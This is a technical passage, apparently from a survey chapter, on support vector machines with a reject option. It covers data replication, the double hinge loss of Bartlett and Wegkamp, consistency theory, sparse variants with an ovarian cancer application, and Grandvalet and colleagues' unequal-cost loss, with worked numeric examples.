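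### Why the stepped cost is hard to minimise

The main objection is that the method needs far more computation than an ordinary SVM. Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues raised this in *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option* and added that the method loses two of the SVM's most attractive properties, convexity and sparsity.

A cost is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. The hinge loss is convex, so SVM training has no inferior local solutions. The stepped cost is not convex, as a positive example with a reject band from −1 to +1 shows. A score of 2 costs 0 and a score of −8 costs 1, so a convex cost could be at most 0.5 at the midpoint, −3, but the stepped cost there is 1. The steps are also flat, so a small movement of the boundary usually leaves the total cost unchanged and gives a solver no direction to follow.

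In a sparse solution, only the support vectors keep a non-zero weight. If a solver smooths the steps into slopes to get a usable gradient, every example has some effect on the solution and tends to keep some weight. Platt's comparison classifier, trained on likelihood, also lacked sparsity.

Bartlett and Wegkamp avoided this difficulty by replacing the stepped loss with a convex one. Another approach keeps the same SVM but changes its training data.

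### Two copies of every example

Sousa and Cardoso (2010), in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option*, started from a simple design with two SVMs. One heavily penalizes mislabelling positives, so its negative labels are reliable, and the other heavily penalizes mislabelling negatives, so its positive labels are reliable. Inputs that the first SVM labels positive and the second labels negative go to a person. But the two boundaries can cross, and beyond the crossing the first SVM returns a reliable "negative" and the second a reliable "positive" for the same input.

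Chow's rule never produces such a region. One of its boundaries lies where η = d and the other where η = 1 − d, and no input can satisfy both when d is below 1/2. Crossing boundaries are therefore an artefact of training the two SVMs separately. Sousa and Cardoso avoided it by adapting a method for ordered classes, such as poor, fair and good, that Cardoso and Joaquim Pinto da Costa had published in 2007. They treated "reject" as a class between −1 and +1. The procedure is:

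1. Make two copies of each training example. Add an extra coordinate to each, with value 0 in copy A and a positive constant h in copy B.
2. Keep the labels, but change the cost of errors. In copy A, mislabelling a positive costs C_high and mislabelling a negative costs C_low. In copy B, the costs are the other way round.
3. Train one ordinary SVM on all the copies.
4. Copy each new input in the same way and score both copies. If they get the same label, return it. If they disagree, abstain.

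The score of a copy is w·x + v·e + b, where e is its extra coordinate and v is the weight on that coordinate. Copy A has its boundary at w·x + b = 0 and copy B at w·x + b + vh = 0. Both use the same w, so the boundaries are parallel and cannot cross. Without the different error penalties, they would coincide. Apart from one extra term, the resulting problem is the standard SVM formulation for finding two parallel hyperplanes. The extra term is the squared distance between the two constants, divided by 2h², so a wide band is penalised less when h is larger. Because the problem can be solved as an ordinary SVM, it is convex and its solution is sparse.

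Sousa and Cardoso set d = C_low/C_high, but their table of losses implies a slightly different value. A rejected example has one copy on the wrong side and incurs a loss of C_low, while a misclassified one has both copies on the wrong side and incurs C_low + C_high. The loss for a rejection relative to an error is therefore C_low/(C_low + C_high). With C_low = 1 and C_high = 5, the intended d is 0.2 but the effective d is 1/6, so the classifier abstains somewhat too often.

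### Six training examples

Take inputs that are single numbers. The negative examples are at −4, −3 and 1, and the positive ones at −1, 3 and 4, so the two in the middle are on the wrong sides. Let h = 1, C_low = 1, C_high = 5 and the SVM constant C = 10. The solution is w = 2/3, b = 5/3 and v = −10/3, which gives these scores:

| Input | Label | Score of copy A | Score of copy B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
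| −4 | −1 | −1.00 | −4.33 | −1 |
| −3 | −1 | −0.33 | −3.67 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 1.00 | −2.33 | reject |
| 1 | −1 | 2.33 | −1.00 | reject |
| 3 | +1 | 3.67 | 0.33 | +1 |
| 4 | +1 | 4.33 | 1.00 | +1 |

The SVM learns one straight line through (−2.5, 0) and (2.5, 1) in the plane formed by the input and the extra coordinate. This line puts copy A's boundary at −2.5 and copy B's at 2.5, and the classifier abstains between them. It rejects the two misplaced examples and labels the other four correctly.

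An ordinary SVM with a threshold does equally well here. With C = 10, its score is x/3, so it mislabels the examples at −1 and 1, whose absolute scores are both 1/3. Any threshold δ between 1/3 and 1 rejects exactly those two. With one feature, the band has only one possible direction, so joint training has little to improve. With more features, the best direction can change with d, as the best medical test did.

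### Curved boundaries

Joint training also helps when the kernel is very flexible. Even when the boundaries are curved, the score is one function of x plus a constant for the copy, so the two boundaries are still contours of the same function and cannot cross.

In the running example of two normal distributions, no threshold on a very flexible SVM could help at d = 0.2. If the SVM instead trains on both copies with costs of 1 and 5, enough data and a negligible penalty on complexity, the best score for copy A is −1, +1 or +3, and the score for copy B is always 2 lower. The SVM rejects when the score for copy A is +1, which happens where η is between 1/7 and 6/7.

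| Method at d = 0.2 | Abstains within this distance of 0 | Rejected | Errors, share of all inputs | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible SVM, best threshold | 0 | 0% | 15.9% | 0.159 |
| Flexible SVM, data replication | 0.896 | 43.0% | 2.9% | 0.115 |
| Chow's rule | 0.693 | 33.4% | 4.5% | 0.112 |

Data replication rejects too much but recovers most of the benefit of abstaining. Lowering C_high from 5 to 3 would reproduce Chow's region exactly in this limit. That differs from the 1 to 4 ratio that the stepped costs suggest, because the SVM minimises the hinge loss instead of the steps.

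### How well it worked

Sousa and Cardoso compared their SVM with a single SVM and a threshold, with two separately trained SVMs and with Fumera and Roli's method. They also built a neural-network version and compared it with the one-network and two-network designs. The binary tasks were:

- 400 points in a square, with a zone where the probability of the positive class changes gradually
- 400 points from two overlapping normal distributions with different spreads
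- 960 assessments of the cosmetic result of breast cancer treatment, with 30 measurements each, grouped into "excellent or good" and "fair or poor"
- a letter recognition task, for the neural networks only

They trained on 5%, 25% or 40% of the data and averaged over 100 random splits. At 5%, the synthetic tasks had only 20 training examples. They plotted accuracy against rejection rate and concluded that their SVM did better overall than the other methods across the whole range of rejection costs. Among the neural networks, the data replication version was often the best.

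The comparison with Fumera and Roli is the least reliable part. Sousa and Cardoso conceded that they might have used the code incorrectly. Because the code handled only flat boundaries, they added products of pairs of features to the inputs, which makes the ideal boundaries of the two synthetic tasks flat. This is reasonable for the synthetic data, but nobody knows the ideal boundary for the breast cancer data.

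Sousa and his colleagues did not test the convex losses that Bartlett and Wegkamp, and Grandvalet and colleagues, had already published. Sousa argued in his thesis that Fumera and Roli's method is the fair comparison because both it and data replication minimise Chow's cost on the training set, which is the number of errors plus d times the number of rejections. This is not very convincing, since data replication also replaces the step functions in that cost with the hinge loss in order to use an ordinary SVM, which makes the convex methods its closest competitors.

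The thesis also gives some numerical evidence on whether to use costs during training or a threshold afterwards. On the first synthetic task, with 60% of the data used for training, Sousa compared one neural network plus a threshold with two networks trained on different error costs. The expected costs below were calculated from his rounded rejection rates and accuracies.

| Rejection cost d | One network: rejected / accuracy on the rest | Two networks: rejected / accuracy on the rest | Expected cost, one network | Expected cost, two networks |
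|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 29% / 91% | 9% / 90% | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 0.24 | 40% / 96% | 30% / 96% | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.04 | 56% / 99% | 66% / 99% | 0.027 | 0.030 |

Using the costs in training helped most when the rejection cost was high, because the single network then abstained far too often. At d = 0.04, the difference was within rounding error. The experiment used networks on one artificial task, so it supports Fumera and Roli's argument but does not test their classifier.

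Data replication extends to more than two ordered classes. With K classes, it places a reject region between each pair of neighbouring classes, which takes 2(K − 1) copies of every example and 2K − 3 extra coordinates. The four original grades of the breast cancer data therefore need six copies and five extra coordinates. *Diagnostic of Pathology on the Vertebral Column with Embedded Reject Option* (Rocha Neto, Sousa and colleagues, 2011) applied an embedded reject option to spinal disorders, with an expert reviewing the difficult cases.

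The larger training set also slows training, which must be repeated for each new value of d. In some of his experiments, Sousa tried only three rejection costs because of the computing time.

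## A convex loss for rejection: Bartlett and Wegkamp

Sousa and Cardoso obtained two parallel boundaries by training on two copies of every example. Two years earlier, Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008), in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, had obtained both boundaries from one copy and one score by changing the SVM's loss. The classifier still abstains when |f(x)| is at most δ, but training now takes the rejection cost d into account and remains a convex problem.

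### The loss

Write z = y f(x), which is positive when the sign of the score matches the label. The loss is

- φ(z) = 1 − az when z is below 0
- φ(z) = 1 − z when z is between 0 and 1
- φ(z) = 0 when z is above 1

with a = (1 − d)/d. Above zero this is the ordinary hinge loss. Below zero it is steeper, so the graph has a second bend at z = 0, which is why later authors call it a double hinge loss. At d = 0.2, a is 4. An example with z = 0.4 has a loss of 0.6, as in an ordinary SVM, but one with z = −0.5 has a loss of 3 instead of 1.5. At d = 1/2, a is 1 and the ordinary hinge loss returns.

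Now take an input whose probability of label +1 is η. Its expected loss at score f is ηφ(f) + (1 − η)φ(−f), which for a = 4 consists of four straight pieces:

- f below −1: η(1 − 4f)
- f between −1 and 0: 1 + (1 − 5η)f
- f between 0 and 1: 1 + (4 − 5η)f
- f above 1: (1 − η)(1 + 4f)

The two outer pieces never fall as f moves away from zero, so one of the bends at −1, 0 and +1 always attains the minimum. At η = 0.5, the slope is −1.5 just left of zero and +1.5 just right of it, so the best score is 0 and the classifier abstains. At η = 0.9, the slopes on the two inner pieces are −3.5 and −0.5, so the loss falls until f = 1 and then rises with slope 0.4. The best score is therefore +1.

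| η | Expected loss at −1 | At 0 | At +1 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0 (reject) |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 (reject) |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 |

For any d, the expected loss at the three bends is η/d, 1 and (1 − η)/d. Multiplied by d, these values become η, d and 1 − η, the expected costs of labelling the input −1, abstaining and labelling it +1. The best score is therefore −1, 0 or +1 exactly where Chow's rule chooses −1, reject or +1. At η = 1 − d, abstaining and labelling the input +1 cost the same, so the expected loss must be flat between 0 and 1, which requires a = (1 − d)/d.

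In the running example of two normal distributions, a very flexible kernel with enough data now gives a score near −1 below x = −0.693, near +1 above x = 0.693, and near 0 between them. Any δ well between 0 and 1 then produces Chow's region at d = 0.2, with an expected cost of 0.112. The same kernel with the ordinary hinge loss could not get below 0.159, and data replication reached 0.115.

### From the surrogate to the real cost

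With limited data, training never finds the exact minimum of the surrogate, as statisticians call a loss that stands in for the real one. Bartlett and Wegkamp therefore also proved a comparison theorem. With δ = 1/2, for every score function f,

expected cost of f − cost of Chow's rule ≤ 2d × (expected surrogate loss of f − its minimum).

For δ below 1/2, the constant is d/δ instead of 2d, and for δ between 1/2 and 1 − d, it is 1. *Classification Methods with Reject Option Based on Convex Risk Minimization* (Yuan and Wegkamp, 2010) gives the sharper constant d/min(δ, 1 − δ), which covers δ on both sides of 1/2.

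The constant depends on how far the score must move before the decision changes. Suppose Chow's rule abstains on an input, but the classifier labels it +1. The label's risk is 1 − η − d higher than that of abstaining. The score's ideal value is 0, but it must be above δ to give this label, and the expected surrogate loss rises between 0 and δ with slope (1 − η − d)/d. The surrogate loss is therefore at least δ(1 − η − d)/d above its minimum, and the excess risk is at most d/δ times that excess. If instead Chow's rule returns +1 and the classifier abstains, the score is at least 1 − δ below its ideal value of 1, and the same calculation gives d/(1 − δ). If the classifier returns the opposite label, the score has crossed the whole abstention band, and the d/δ bound still holds.

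At δ = 1/2 both ratios equal 2d, and moving δ either way makes one of them larger. If d ≤ δ ≤ 1 − d, then δ and 1 − δ are both at least d, so neither ratio exceeds 1.

This bound justifies minimising the surrogate. Minimising Chow's cost directly on the training set is typically NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Minimising the surrogate is a convex problem, and reducing its excess lowers an upper bound on Chow's cost. The factor 2d makes the bound look tighter than it is. The minimum surrogate loss equals the cost of Chow's rule divided by d, so in proportional terms the factor is 2. A surrogate loss 10% above its minimum guarantees an expected cost at most 20% above that of Chow's rule.

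The minimum in the theorem is over all functions, so the guarantee can be loose when the model is too simple to come near that minimum. A linear classifier trained on the running example at d = 0.2 converges to f(x) = 0.754x, which has a surrogate loss of 0.628, compared with a minimum of 0.560.

| δ | Constant | Guaranteed excess cost, at most | Abstains within this distance of 0 | Actual expected cost | Actual excess |
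|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.068 | 0.265 | 0.129 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.027 | 0.663 | 0.112 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.068 | 1.062 | 0.121 | 0.009 |

At δ = 1/2, the rejection region almost matches Chow's, which extends to 0.693. The close match is partly luck, since at d = 0.4 the same calculation gives a best δ of 0.24, well below the recommended 1/2. Grandvalet and colleagues use the same loss, up to scaling, with a δ that varies with d.

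### Training with a kernel

The new loss is the hinge loss plus a second penalty for being on the wrong side:

φ(z) = max(0, 1 − z) + ((1 − 2d)/d) max(0, −z).

At d = 0.2, the factor on the second term is 3. With a kernel K, the score has the form f(x) = Σ cᵢ K(xᵢ, x), with one weight cᵢ per training example, and training solves

minimise (1/n) Σ (ξᵢ + ((1 − 2d)/d) ζᵢ)

subject to

- ΣΣ cᵢcⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ R²
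- ξᵢ ≥ 0 and ξᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)
- ζᵢ ≥ 0 and ζᵢ ≥ −yᵢ f(xᵢ)

ξᵢ measures how far example i falls short of the margin, and ζᵢ measures how far it is on the wrong side. The limit R replaces the constant C of the standard SVM, and a smaller R forces a smoother score. General-purpose convex solvers can solve this problem.

The six training examples from the previous section show what the second penalty does. The negative examples are at −4, −3 and 1, and the positive ones are at −1, 3 and 4. An ordinary SVM gave the score x/3. At d = 0.2, with K(x, z) = xz and R at least 1/4, the new loss gives x/4, because the two misplaced examples now pull the slope down four times as hard. These two have absolute scores of 0.25, and the other four have 0.75 or 1. With δ = 1/2, the classifier rejects the two misplaced examples and labels the rest correctly. The ordinary SVM could do the same, but only after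 a search for a suitable δ.

The formula has no constant b, so with a Gaussian kernel the score far from the training data shrinks to 0 instead of b, and the classifier abstains there. Bartlett and Wegkamp designed their loss for ambiguity rejection. This limited outlier rejection is a side effect, and it disappears when the boundary is linear.

### How quickly the cost falls with more data

For an arbitrary problem, the part of the excess loss that comes from having only n examples usually shrinks like n^(−1/2), so a tenfold reduction takes 100 times as much data. Bartlett and Wegkamp proved that it shrinks faster when η is rarely close to d or 1 − d. Their margin condition requires constants c and α such that, for every t > 0,

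P(|η(X) − d| ≤ t) ≤ c t^α and P(|η(X) − (1 − d)| ≤ t) ≤ c t^α.

Radu Herbei and Wegkamp had used the same condition for plug-in rules in 2006. With α = 0, it always holds and so places no restriction on the distribution. With α = ∞, η stays a fixed distance away from both d and 1 − d. If η(X) has a bounded density near those two values, the condition holds with α = 1. In the running example at d = 0.2, about 1.5% of inputs have η within 0.01 of 0.2.

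For a class of bounded score functions that is not too rich, the theorem bounds the expected excess surrogate loss by twice the smallest excess in the class plus a term that shrinks like n^(−(1 + α)/(2 + α)), up to logarithms. This rate is n^(−1/2) for α = 0, n^(−2/3) for α = 1 and n^(−1) for α = ∞. Reducing the term tenfold takes about 32 times as much data when α = 1 and 10 times as much when α = ∞. The term shrinks more slowly for richer classes. If the logarithm of the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the class grows like ε^(−p), the rate becomes n^(−(1 + α)/(2 + p + α + pα)).

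The condition has this effect because it limits the noise in comparing two classifiers. When η is near d, labelling an input and rejecting it have nearly the same expected loss, but their losses on a single example can differ widely. If such inputs are rare, a classifier that is nearly as good as the ideal one must also agree with it on most inputs. The random variation in the difference between their losses then shrinks along with the average difference, so fewer examples are needed to tell which classifier is better.

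For d below 1/2, the condition concerns only the two edges of the rejection region, so it doesn't matter how many inputs have η near 1/2. A problem with many such inputs can therefore be fast to learn with a reject option, even though it would be slow to learn without one. At d = 1/2, the theorem applies to the ordinary SVM and removes a restriction on η near 0 and 1 that some earlier proofs needed.

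The theorem has two practical limits. It covers classifiers that minimise the surrogate over a fixed class of bounded functions. Bartlett and Wegkamp noted that an SVM with a penalty term needs further analysis. The fast rate also applies only to the second term of the bound. The ideal score jumps between −1, 0 and +1, but a Gaussian kernel with a fixed limit R gives a smooth score, so the first term usually stays above zero unless R grows with the amount of data.

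Nobody can check the margin condition without knowing η. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions*, showed that allowing abstention can remove the need for it. Their method starts from a class of classifiers that never abstain. On half the data, it finds the classifier with the fewest errors, g, and all those that do nearly as well. It pairs each of these with g, returning a label where the two agree and abstaining where they disagree. It then uses the other half to select the pair with the lowest cost. For any distribution, the excess cost shrinks like 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor, even if abstaining costs 0.49.

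This bound is weaker than it may sound, because it compares with the best non-abstaining classifier in the class. Bartlett and Wegkamp compare with Chow's rule, whose expected loss is never higher. The bound also contains the factor 1/(1/2 − d), which is 100 at d = 0.49. Finding the classifier with the fewest training errors is intractable for many classes.

### Which other losses allow consistent rejection

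Yuan and Wegkamp asked which convex losses could do the same job. A loss φ and a threshold δ are consistent if the score that minimises the expected loss, cut at ±δ, reproduces Chow's rule. They proved that this happens exactly when φ has a slope at both δ and −δ, the slope at δ is negative, and

φ′(δ) / (φ′(δ) + φ′(−δ)) = d.

At an input with η = 1 − d, predicting +1 and rejecting are equally good under Chow's rule, so the expected loss should be smallest when the score is δ. Its slope there is (1 − d)φ′(δ) − dφ′(−δ), and setting this to zero gives the equation.

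| Loss | φ(z) | Required δ | δ at d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | (1 − z)² | 1 − 2d | 0.6 |
| Squared hinge | max(0, 1 − z)² | 1 − 2d | 0.6 |
| Exponential, used in boosting | exp(−z) | ½ ln(1/d − 1) | 0.693 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + exp(−z)) | ln(1/d − 1) | 1.386 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | none | none |
| Bartlett and Wegkamp's | as above | any between 0 and 1 | any between 0 and 1 |

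For the hinge loss, the ratio is 1/2 when δ is below 1 and 0 when δ is above 1, so it never equals a d between 0 and 1/2. This generalizes what the running example showed for a very flexible SVM. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* obtains an excess-cost bound for the plain hinge loss by using it in classifiers with unequal error costs instead of thresholding one score.

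The comparison theorem for the other consistent losses in the table contains a square root. For squared error, an excess surrogate loss of 0.01 guarantees only that the excess cost is at most 0.1. For Bartlett and Wegkamp's loss at d = 0.2 and δ = 1/2, the same excess surrogate loss guarantees an excess cost of at most 0.004. But squared error and the other smooth losses are more strongly curved, so their excess surrogate loss falls like 1/n, up to logarithms, without any margin condition. The square root slows this rate, but with the margin condition added, the exponent for the excess cost is again (1 + α)/(2 + α). The theory therefore gives no clear reason to expect faster convergence from the new loss.

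The minimiser for the logistic loss is the log-odds of the positive class, so one trained model works for every d, and the user only changes δ. Bartlett and Wegkamp's score shows only where η lies relative to d and 1 − d, so the model must be retrained for each new d. But their solution can be sparse, because a positive example in a clear region can have a score of 1 or more and drop out of the sum. With the squared hinge loss, the ideal score is 2η − 1, which reaches 1 only where η = 1, so most examples keep a nonzero weight.

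Yuan and Wegkamp also extended their condition to unequal error costs, with a separate threshold for each label. *On Reject and Refine Options in Multicategory Classification* (2017) builds on Bartlett and Wegkamp's loss to extend the reject option to more than two classes.

### Many features and few examples

The kernel version limits the size of the score function but still uses every feature. Gene-expression studies have thousands of features and perhaps a few hundred patients, and most of the genes are irrelevant. Wegkamp addressed this case in *Lasso type classifiers with a reject option* (2007), and Wegkamp and Yuan developed it in *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option* (2011), which has the same title as Grandvalet and colleagues' paper. The score is a weighted sum of M given functions of the input, f(x) = Σ λⱼ fⱼ(x), and training minimises the average surrogate loss plus r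 Σ |λⱼ|. The absolute values push many weights to exactly zero. Because the loss is the largest of 0, 1 − z and 1 − az, training is a linear program that standard software can solve.

Wegkamp and Yuan proved that, with high probability, the excess surrogate loss of the trained classifier is at most that of any fixed choice of weights, plus 3r times the sum of the absolute values of those weights, plus a negligible remainder. The result requires r to be at least of order √(log M / n) when M exceeds n. The number of features therefore has little effect, and going from 200 to 20,000 raises the main term in r by only about a third. But the constants are large. With d = 0.25, 100 examples and 200 features bounded by 1, the theorem requires r above 9, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. In their experiments, they tuned r instead.

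A further theorem gives fast rates for any α, provided that the ideal score is a combination of a few of the given functions and that those functions are not too correlated. The first condition is demanding because the ideal score is a step function. In the running example, it holds if the list includes steps at −0.693 and 0.693, each of which then gets half the weight. It never holds for a weighted sum of the raw features.

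Wegkamp and Yuan's simulation was in effect the running example with irrelevant features added. They drew 50 positive and 50 negative examples with 200 normally distributed features, of which only the first two differed between the classes. Along the best direction, the class means are again +1 and −1 and the standard deviation is 1. At d = 0.25, the best classifier that never abstains has a risk of 0.159 and Chow's rule has a risk of 0.127, so rejection can reduce the risk by at most about a fifth. Over 200 repetitions, the SVM with rejection came closer to the risk of Chow's rule than an SVM with the same kind of penalty and no reject option. This shows that abstaining helps, but not that the new loss is better than a threshold on an ordinary SVM.

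Their second test used 200 points in the plane and 100 Gaussian bumps on a regular grid. At d = 0.25, the learned rejection region resembled Chow's except in areas without training points, where the classifier abstained. A Gaussian kernel with no constant b has the same side effect.

### Ovarian cancer patients

Kong, Wang and Wahba (2014), in *Using distance covariance for improved variable selection*, applied the sparse version to data on advanced ovarian cancer. Most patients with this cancer receive chemotherapy after surgery, but some tumours resist it. The data came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, and covered 191 patients who had responded to the drugs and 88 who had not. The data included activity measurements for about 12,000 genes per patient.

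They first ranked the genes by distance correlation, a measure of dependence that also detects curved relationships, and added genes from the top until the joint dependence on the outcome stopped rising. This left 82 genes. They then trained the SVM with d = 1/4, δ = 1/2 and r = 4:

| Decision | Patients | Responded to chemotherapy | Resistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will respond | 131 | 123 | 8 |
| Resistant | 15 | 1 | 14 |
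| No decision | 133 | 67 | 66 |

The classifier labelled 146 patients and got nine wrong, or 6%. It abstained on 48%, including three quarters of the resistant patients, whom doctors most want to identify. Kong and colleagues chose the genes and trained the SVM on the same data set, so the error rate is too optimistic.

To get a fairer estimate, they randomly split the patients into training, tuning and test sets 50 times, and chose the genes each time using only the training set. They also repeated the whole procedure after shuffling the outcomes among the patients, which destroys any real link between outcomes and genes.

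| d | Outcomes | Splits in which the SVM labelled any test patient | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test patients labelled, of about 74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | real | 50 | 83% | 69% | 49 |
| 1/3 | shuffled | 49 | 80% | 69% | 56 |
| 1/4 | real | 43 | 94% | 78% | 20 |
| 1/4 | shuffled | 28 | 92% | 69% | 25 |
| 1/5 | real | 37 | 94% | 82% | 11 |
| 1/5 | shuffled | 9 | 97% | 71% | 25 |

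The accuracies and the last column are averages over the splits in which the SVM labelled at least one test patient. Training accuracy was almost as high with shuffled outcomes as with real ones, because among 12,000 genes some always match the outcome by chance. Test accuracy with shuffled outcomes stayed near 68%, the share of patients who respond. With real outcomes it rose as d fell, so the genes carry some information. The reject option also protected against false patterns. At d = 1/5 with shuffled outcomes, the tuning set led the SVM to abstain on every test patient in 41 of the 50 splits.

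The gain in expected cost was small. At d = 1/4, about 22% of the labels on test patients were wrong, so each label cost about 0.03 less than abstaining. The SVM labelled only 20 of about 74 patients, so the cost per patient was about 0.24, compared with 0.25 for abstaining on everyone. At d = 1/3 the cost was about 0.315, the same as for predicting that every patient will respond.

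## Unequal costs and the choice of threshold: the SVM of Grandvalet and colleagues

Bartlett and Wegkamp's loss penalises a missed case and a false alarm equally. Doctors rarely consider the two equally bad, because missing a tumour usually does more harm than ordering a needless biopsy. In the same year, 2008, Grandvalet and colleagues published a double hinge loss that allows the two errors to have different costs. They derived it from probabilities, which led them to a different rule for when to abstain.

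### Two thresholds from four costs

Let c₊ be the cost of missing a positive case and c₋ the cost of a false alarm. Abstaining costs r₊ on a positive case and r₋ on a negative one. For an input whose probability of label +1 is η, the expected costs are:

- label −1: c₊η
- abstain: r₊η + r₋(1 − η)
- label +1: c₋(1 − η)

Abstaining is cheapest when η lies between

p₋ = r₋/(c₊ − r₊ + r₋) and p₊ = (c₋ − r₋)/(c₋ − r₋ + r₊).

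This interval exists only if r₊/c₊ + r₋/c₋ is below 1. When both errors cost 1 and every rejection costs d, the two thresholds are d and 1 − d, as in Chow's rule.

Suppose a miss costs 5, a false alarm 1 and a rejection 0.4. Then p₋ = 0.4/5 = 0.08 and p₊ = 0.6/1 = 0.6. The classifier abstains on a patient with a 10% chance of disease, although "healthy" would be right nine times out of ten, because that label would cost 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 on average, more than a rejection. It labels a patient with a 65% chance as ill, because that label costs only 0.35 × 1 = 0.35 on average.

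In the running example of two normal distributions, these costs give a rejection region from −1.221 to 0.203, mostly on the negative side. The classifier abstains on 33.6% of inputs and has an expected cost of 0.225, compared with 0.300 for the best classifier that never abstains, which switches labels at η = 1/6.

### A loss that touches the logistic loss twice

The derivation starts from logistic regression, which estimates η by 1/(1 + exp(−f)) for a score f. Its loss on a positive example is log(1 + exp(−f)). Minimising this loss gives up sparsity to estimate η everywhere, but Chow's rule needs accurate estimates only near p₋ and p₊.

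*A Probabilistic Interpretation of SVMs with an Application to Unbalanced Classification* (Grandvalet, Mariéthoz and Bengio, 2006) showed that the ordinary hinge loss can be interpreted as a loosened version of a logistic loss. Multiplied by log 2, the hinge loss touches the curve log(1 + 4^(−f)) at f = 0 and lies below it elsewhere. Under this interpretation, a score determines the probability exactly only at the boundary, where it is 1/2. A score of 0.5 is compatible with any probability from 0.65 to 0.71, and a score of 1 with any from 0.75 to 1. An example beyond the margin can therefore have probability 1, which is why it has no loss and does not affect the solution.

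For unequal costs without a reject option, Grandvalet and colleagues moved the point of contact to the probability where the best label changes. They tested this on forest survey data with 11,000 training examples and 99,000 test examples, about one in eleven of them positive. When a miss cost 100 times as much as a false alarm, the new loss had an average cost of 0.295, compared with 0.403 for an SVM with cost-weighted penalties. Re-tuning the constant b of the weighted SVM on separate data lowered its cost to 0.291, about the same as the new loss achieved without tuning.

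A reject option has two probabilities where the decision changes, so the 2008 loss touches the logistic loss at both. Where the estimated probability is p, the score is log(p/(1 − p)), and the tangent to the logistic loss for a positive example is

−(1 − p)f + H(p), with H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The loss for a positive example is the larger of the tangents at p₋ and p₊, or zero if both are negative:

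max(−(1 − p₋)f + H(p₋), −(1 − p₊)f + H(p₊), 0).

For a negative example it is

max(p₊f + H(p₊), p₋f + H(p₋), 0).

With thresholds of 0.08 and 0.6, these become max(−0.92f + 0.279, −0.4f + 0.673, 0) and max(0.6f + 0.673, 0.08f + 0.279, 0). The bends are at −3.48, −0.76 and 1.68, and one of them always minimises the expected loss:

| η | Expected loss at −3.48 | At −0.76 | At 1.68 | Best decision |
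|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 1.60 | −1 |
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 0.45 | 1.18 | reject |
| 0.7 | 2.44 | 0.75 | 0.50 | +1 |

After training, the classifier treats the score as if it came from logistic regression. It returns +1 for scores above log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, returns −1 for scores below log(0.08/0.92) = −2.44, and abstains in between.

The loss depends on the four costs only through p₋ and p₊, so it discards some information about them. If a miss costs 1.32, a false alarm 0.68, and a rejection 0.4 on a positive case and 0.08 on a negative one, the thresholds are again 0.08 and 0.6, and the training loss is identical. But under the first set of costs, a wrong decision near η = 0.08 adds five times as much cost as one equally far from 0.6, while under the second set both add the same amount. With unlimited data this does not matter, because Chow's rule is the same for both sets. With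 a small training set, the classifier has to give up accuracy somewhere, and the loss cannot direct the errors to the threshold where they cost less.

### Consistency

Grandvalet and colleagues proved that the expected cost of their classifier converges to that of Chow's rule as the number of training examples, n, grows. The result requires a kernel flexible enough to approximate any continuous function, such as the Gaussian kernel. The weight λ on the complexity penalty must also shrink to zero, but slowly enough that nλ²/log n grows without limit. For example, λ = n^(−1/4) meets this condition, while λ = n^(−1/2) shrinks too fast.

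The proof uses a general theorem by Ingo Steinwart, so it only has to show that, at every η, the score that minimises the expected loss leads to the same decision as Chow's rule. The bends ensure this, because −3.48 is below the lower threshold, −0.76 is between the two and 1.68 is above the upper one. Unlike Bartlett and Wegkamp's fast rates, the theorem covers SVMs trained with a penalty term, as they are in practice, but it doesn't show how much data is enough.

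The check also doesn't single out the thresholds −2.44 and 0.41, since any upper threshold between the bends at −0.76 and 1.68 would pass it. At η = 0.6 exactly, the expected loss is flat between those bends, so any score in that range minimizes it, and 0.41 is only the value that logistic regression would give. The argument for 0.41 therefore assumes that a real SVM, with limited data and a smooth kernel, behaves somewhat like logistic regression near the thresholds, which experiments would have to test.

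### Training with five groups of examples

Each loss is a sum of two ordinary hinges. In the worked case, a positive example contributes 0.4 max(0, 1.68 − f) + 0.52 max(0, −0.76 − f). Training therefore remains a convex quadratic problem. In its dual form, which solves for the weights of the training examples directly, the score is again a weighted sum of kernel values plus a constant b. How large a weight an example can have depends on where its score falls. C is the constant that sets the importance of the training loss:

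| Group | Positive example | Its weight | Negative example | Its weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently right | f above 1.68 | 0 | f below −3.48 | 0 |
| On the outer bend | f = 1.68 | 0 to 0.4C | f = −3.48 | 0 to 0.08C |
| Between the bends | f from −0.76 to 1.68 | 0.4C | f from −3.48 to −0.76 | 0.08C |
| On the inner bend | f = −0.76 | 0.4C to 0.92C | f = −0.76 | 0.08C to 0.6C |
| Beyond the inner bend | f below −0.76 | 0.92C | f above −0.76 | 0.6C |

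Only the examples that sit exactly on a bend have an unknown weight. If the program knew which examples those were, it could find their weights and b by solving one set of linear equations. The algorithm, an extension of an existing SVM solver called SimpleSVM, guesses the groups and corrects them one example at a time:

1. Assign every example to a group. A good start is the solution for a slightly different C.
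2. Solve the linear equations for the examples on the bends.
3. If a weight falls outside its allowed range, move from the old weights towards the new ones only until the first weight reaches its limit. Put that example in the neighbouring group and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, look for an example whose score contradicts its group. If there is one, move it to a bend and return to step 2. If there is none, the solution is exact.

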